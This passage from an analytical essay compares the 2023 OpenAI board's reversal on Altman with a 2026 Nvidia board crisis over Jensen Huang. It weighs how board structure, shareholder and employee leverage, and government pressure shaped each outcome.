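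Lawmakers from both parties are still investigating whether restricted chips reached China, and three House committees were due to interview Huang in the week after his return. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer promised further investigations. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, has opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Nolan cites. A damaging finding in any of these inquiries could force the board to reconsider Huang's position.

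### Nvidia beside OpenAI

| Point | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive's equity | None | About 3.6%, with the same share of the votes |
| Nonprofit or trust control | A nonprofit's directors controlled the business | None; shareholders elect the board |
| Compute partner | Microsoft offered to hire the staff | None; Nvidia is itself a supplier |
| Employees' leverage | 97% signed a letter threatening to leave | A minority reportedly signed a petition, with no reported threat to leave |
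| Reason for removal | Lack of candour | Breach of the code of conduct, and perhaps lack of candour |

Nvidia had no controlling nonprofit or compute partner, so a founder's return requires neither. It also doesn't require most of the staff to threaten to leave. At both companies, the chief executive's equity gave him too few votes to protect himself, and the board complained about conduct.

Nvidia's reversal weakens the claim that OpenAI's board had to reverse itself because of its structure. It also counts against Fried and Reiter's doubt that such a meltdown would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at risk, since Nvidia's directors did answer to such people and their decision still caused a crisis. But Fried and Reiter could fairly reply that the scandal began the crisis, and that accountable directors ended it before it destroyed the company.

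OpenAI's mission may still explain why its directors acted at all, since Nvidia's directors acted only after a public scandal and nothing comparable had happened at OpenAI.

At both OpenAI and Nvidia, people who could seriously harm the company wanted the founder back, and the board had only an interim replacement. Their support probably matters more than the lack of a successor. Uber had no successor in June 2017 either, but its main investors wanted Kalanick gone, and he stayed out. The pressure came from staff and Microsoft at OpenAI, and from falling shares and the White House at Nvidia. The explanation based on leverage fits both cases only if it includes shareholders and governments as well as employees and suppliers.

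Nvidia's case also makes it less likely that good preparation alone would have saved OpenAI's board. Nvidia's directors acted unanimously, had a cooperative interim chief executive and hired outside lawyers before Huang left, but they still gave way. They had, however, waited five days to explain the resignation, and they might have held out longer with a permanent successor already in place.

One limit of the comparison is that the accusations differ. Huang's misconduct was largely personal, and he admitted some of it and apologised, whereas Altman denied deceiving the board. A board can more easily forgive an affair than work with someone it believes is lying to it about the business.

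OpenAI also had no public share price, so its directors did not see a minute-by-minute market reaction to their decision, and no president telephoned them. If Trump's call was decisive, Nvidia's reversal is mainly evidence of what a government can do to a board, and much weaker evidence of what shareholders would have achieved alone.
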